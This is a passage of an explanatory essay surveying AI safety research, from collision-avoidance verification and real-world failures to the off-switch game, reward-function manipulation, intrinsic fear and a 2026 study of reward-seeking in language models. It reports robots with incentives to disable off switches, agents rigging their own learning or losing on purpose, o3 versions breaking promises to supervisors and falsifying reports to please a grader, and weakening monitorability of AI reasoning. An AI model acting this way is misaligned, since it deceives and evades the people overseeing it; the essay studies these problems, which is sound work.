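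Suppose the system has one last chance to alert the pilots, and the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 10 for an alert. If the chance of a near-collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 5 without an alert and 10 + 1 = 11 with one, so the system gives no alert. If the chances are 5% and 1%, the expected penalties are 50 and 10 + 10 = 20, so the system gives the alert. Alerts carry a penalty because pilots who hear too many false alarms may stop trusting the alerts.

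Engineers can test such a table on a very large number of simulated encounters before anyone relies on it. They can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Concrete Problems praised work of this kind on aircraft collision avoidance, but noted that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

Proof is difficult partly because it needs a precise requirement. A minimum distance between two aircraft is easy to state, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Even for aircraft, a proof is reliable only if its assumptions are accurate, such as how quickly pilots follow collision-avoidance advice.

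### When people don't use the safeguards

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) also focused mainly on what people do. They compared three of the five problems with failures of real systems and argued that the technical descriptions left out much of what had gone wrong.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of drivers' behavior but rarely did. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016, seven months before the workshop, the car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but relied too heavily on the automation.

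Raji and Dobbe's medical example was an IBM Watson-based cancer adviser on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, experts revised the lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project closed before any doctor was confident enough to use the system on patients.

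From these cases and one about privacy at Netflix, Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety research should pay attention to errors in engineering practice, test its ideas against real cases, and consider everyone a system affects. None of Amodei and colleagues' five problems is about implementation errors, so the first point is a fair criticism of their list, though it is slightly unfair to them because their definition of accidents includes such errors. A handful of chosen cases are not enough to estimate how often each cause is to blame.

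Engineering checklists address the first point well. If the Watson team had followed the ML Test Score, it would have had to measure how much the advice worsened as the model aged. The question about dialects in the Google interviews is a small example of a checklist that made engineers think about people unlike themselves.

The Uber crash would have been harder to prevent with a checklist. The company already had a way to monitor its drivers, but managers seldom used it. The ML Test Score gives a full point for an automatic test, and a team could earn that point while ignoring the alarms. It also has no test of whether a customer at the wheel understands what the car can't do. The privacy case arose from Netflix's decision to use customer records for a public competition, not from a bug. A checklist that engineers fill in for themselves gives those customers no say in such a decision.

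### Monitoring today

One question in the NIPS abstract was how to deploy autonomous systems at a scale where people can no longer monitor them all. Developers now commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the research behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

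## Learning what people want and avoiding catastrophic actions

Krakovna's round-up includes three workshop papers, about off switches for robots, agents that learn their goals while pursuing them, and agents that keep repeating disastrous mistakes. No copy of the off-switch poster or the 2016 paper on learning goals has been found, so both are known only from Krakovna's summaries, which are at most two sentences each. Krakovna thanked Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper on learning goals, for feedback on the round-up, so at least that summary is probably accurate.

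Anca Dragan's talk, *Learning Reliable Objectives*, probably belongs with these papers, although Dragan's page on the conference website gives no details beyond the title. The talk may well have drawn on a paper about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that Dragan had recently co-written for the main conference. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and infers a reward function that would explain it. In the cooperative version, the person also teaches, for example by showing a robot how to make coffee instead of just making it while the robot watches.

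### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, posted the month before the workshop and revised in June 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that would give a robot a reason to leave the switch alone. Their robot's goal is to do what is good for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is, so the person's decision to press the switch gives it useful information.

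The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without asking (for instance, by disabling the switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. For example, a gardening robot might be deciding whether to strip the ivy from a house. There is a 60% chance that the owner would be glad, making the action worth +10, and a 40% chance that the owner loves the ivy, making it worth −10.

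| Robot's choice | If the owner wants the ivy gone | If the owner loves the ivy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an owner who is always right | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask an owner who is right 60% of the time | +6 | −4 | 2 |
| Ask an owner who is right 50% of the time | +5 | −5 | 1 |

Asking an owner who is always right is worth 4 points more than acting alone, because the owner stops the robot only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote the robot's incentive to ask as

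Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the person, E is an average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. They proved that if the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's beliefs leave some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad.

The advantage disappears if the owner is right only 60% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the game to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and the average of 2 in that row follows from its results. (The main theorem as printed has a slip that would give 1.2, but the formula in the proof gives 2.) When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, asking helps only if the person is more likely to be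 right than the robot's best guess. If the robot were 95% sure that the ivy should go, asking an owner who was right 90% of the time would not help.

Ignoring an attempt to switch the robot off is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. But the calculation depends on the robot's confidence. A robot that was 95% sure and wrong would have the same reason to ignore its owner, and nothing in the game would correct it.

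The game also leaves out the burden on the owner of answering the robot. If an interruption took more than 4 points from the owner, even a perfect judge wouldn't be worth consulting about the ivy. Wängberg and colleagues noted that a robot that was too uncertain would defer too often to be of much use.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also made the simplifying assumption that people err mostly when little is at stake, with π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, someone judges an action worth 10 points correctly 88% of the time, but an action worth 1 point only 55% of the time. People also get important decisions wrong, particularly when they don't understand what a machine is proposing. Wängberg and colleagues considered the assumption often unnatural.

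### When obedience has a price

The workshop poster *Should Robots Have Off Switches?*, by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, examined harmful effects of giving agents an incentive to comply in the off-switch game, according to Krakovna. The last row of the table may illustrate one such effect. If the owner is right only half the time, asking yields 1 point on average and acting alone yields 2. Rewarding the robot for asking would make it easier to stop, but the owner would lose a point on average each time it asked.

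The same three researchers and Dragan returned to the question the next year in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders. A blindly obedient robot would follow every order. Their alternative robot treats each order as evidence about the person's preferences, then takes the action it estimates the person would most prefer. For example, if someone tells their car to take the quiet road home on nine evenings and the motorway on the tenth, the car might treat the tenth order as a mistake and take the quiet road.

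Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that makes the best possible use of this evidence does at least as well on average as an obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person never gives a bad order. The worse the person's orders are, the more the independent robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn, because bad orders are poor evidence.

The proof requires the robot to have an accurate model of the person. Perhaps the driver was in a hurry on the tenth evening, and the car's model doesn't account for hurry. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient, and it still does better than one that always obeys. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should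 therefore err on the side of including extra features.

They also suggested a way for the robot to detect a missing feature. Maximum likelihood, a simple method of estimating preferences, picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. A robot that uses it should nearly always follow the first order, since it has no other evidence. If it would refuse that order, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should be more obedient. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should decide for themselves in the long run but err on the side of obedience for now. That advice is reasonable, but it is based on proofs and on simulations with ten actions and ten features, without human participants.

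### Agents that influence what they learn

These models treat the person's preferences as fixed, so the robot can only discover them. But an agent that learns from people may be able to change what they tell it. In their workshop paper, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Armstrong and Leike considered an agent that learns its reward function while earning reward. According to Krakovna's summary, they discussed ways to reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate the learning process.

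The formal treatment came much later, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and who accepts the answer of whichever parent they ask first. Rewards come more easily in banking, so success there is worth 10 and success in medicine is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants as much reward as possible asks the mother, and so picks the easier career without finding out which one is right.

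Armstrong and colleagues described a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability, based on everything the agent has done and observed. They call the process unriggable if no behaviour by the agent can change the expected reward function, meaning the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions may reveal but can't alter. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

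P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the agent's history, and the sum runs over every possible environment μ. In the career example, the answer depends on what the parents would say:

| Parents' answers | What the child's choice of parent changes | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the same, with either career equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | The answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
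| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | The career | Riggable |

A riggable process can make an agent waste reward. Suppose asking the mother requires a long journey, which takes away 2 points. The child would end up with 8 points as a banker after asking her, or 1 point as a doctor after asking the father. The child therefore makes the journey, even though it loses 2 points by the standards of either career.

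An unriggable process isn't always safe either. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to earn reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule and loses on purpose.

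As one remedy, Armstrong and colleagues proposed basing the reward function on what the agent would have learned under some fixed behaviour. If the fixed behaviour is to ask the father, the child's goal is to become a doctor whichever parent the child asks. This removes the reason to manipulate, but the child must then work out what the father would have said. The analysis assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect its learning and plans accordingly. It identifies designs that would reward manipulation, but does not establish how soon a real system would discover the opportunity.

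### Remembering rare disasters

An agent can also fail when its designers know exactly what it must avoid, because it may learn to avoid a disaster and then forget. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) named this problem after Sisyphus, who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever. The 2018 paper is a later version of the workshop paper, with a partly different list of authors, so its experiments may differ from those presented in Barcelona.

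They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. The network trains on a store of past experiences. For each one, it moves its estimate towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next situation. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

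Once an agent learns to avoid a cliff, it stops falling, so its own improvement causes a distributional shift in its training data. The old falls become a tiny part of that data or drop out entirely. As the network trains on other things, its estimates for the cliff edge drift until the agent walks off again. A bigger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the falls.

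Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model F. After each catastrophe, the program files the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It trains F on equal numbers of both, so that F gives each situation a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to lead to catastrophe soon. Catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep every dangerous example. The DQN's target becomes

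r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. (The 2018 text leaves γ out of this formula but includes it in the ordinary one.) If the ordinary target is 12.9, λ is 40 and the fear score is 0.2, the new target is 4.9.

Such a penalty might make the agent too cautious, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, the best policy for the original problem spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, and the fear model is accurate. The best policy for the altered problem then loses at most λε in average reward. If ε = 1%, this limit is 0.005 for λ = 0.5 but 0.4 for λ = 40, so the guarantee is weak when the penalty is large.

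The first test was Adventure Seeker, a toy game that Lipton and colleagues designed to expose the problem. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the top. An ordinary DQN quickly learns to avoid the edge, but later starts climbing at every step. With a fear factor of 40 and a danger zone of five steps, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help.

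In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short danger zone, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a zone of 20 steps.

Results on three Atari games, with a fear factor of 0.5, were less clear. The fear model led to more reward and fewer deaths in Asteroids, and to more reward but about as many deaths in Seaquest. The largest improvement was in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, though this is better evidence of faster learning than of safety. The ordinary DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned to score.

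The method also needs some catastrophes to learn from. Lipton and colleagues mentioned a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, up to the point where it cuts the customer. Intrinsic fear might keep the robot from repeating that mistake indefinitely, but it would have to cut at least one customer first.

### Reward-seeking in language models

The robot in the off-switch game asks for approval because approval is evidence that an action is good. A system might instead learn to pursue approval for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for this in language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward.

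Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Asking the model to choose between a high score and the intended behaviour doesn't reliably reveal its aim, since some models recognized the question as a test and picked the answer they expected testers to like.

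Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents had to give the grader and the leaders opposing preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

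In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its training, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
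|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw the documents. Believing that the grader wanted results therefore changed little, and the large effect came from believing that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, also showed a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

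Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training progressed, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users, company leaders and even an invented EU law. How often they followed each of those three over the others changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

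To test the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders, and checked whether it could identify each one. It mostly could, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The method may therefore be better at showing changes in a model than at showing whom the model ultimately favours.

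Training a model to cheat on its tests also increased reward-seeking. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. More training against bad behaviour may not undo this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can score as well as one that does what its developers intend.
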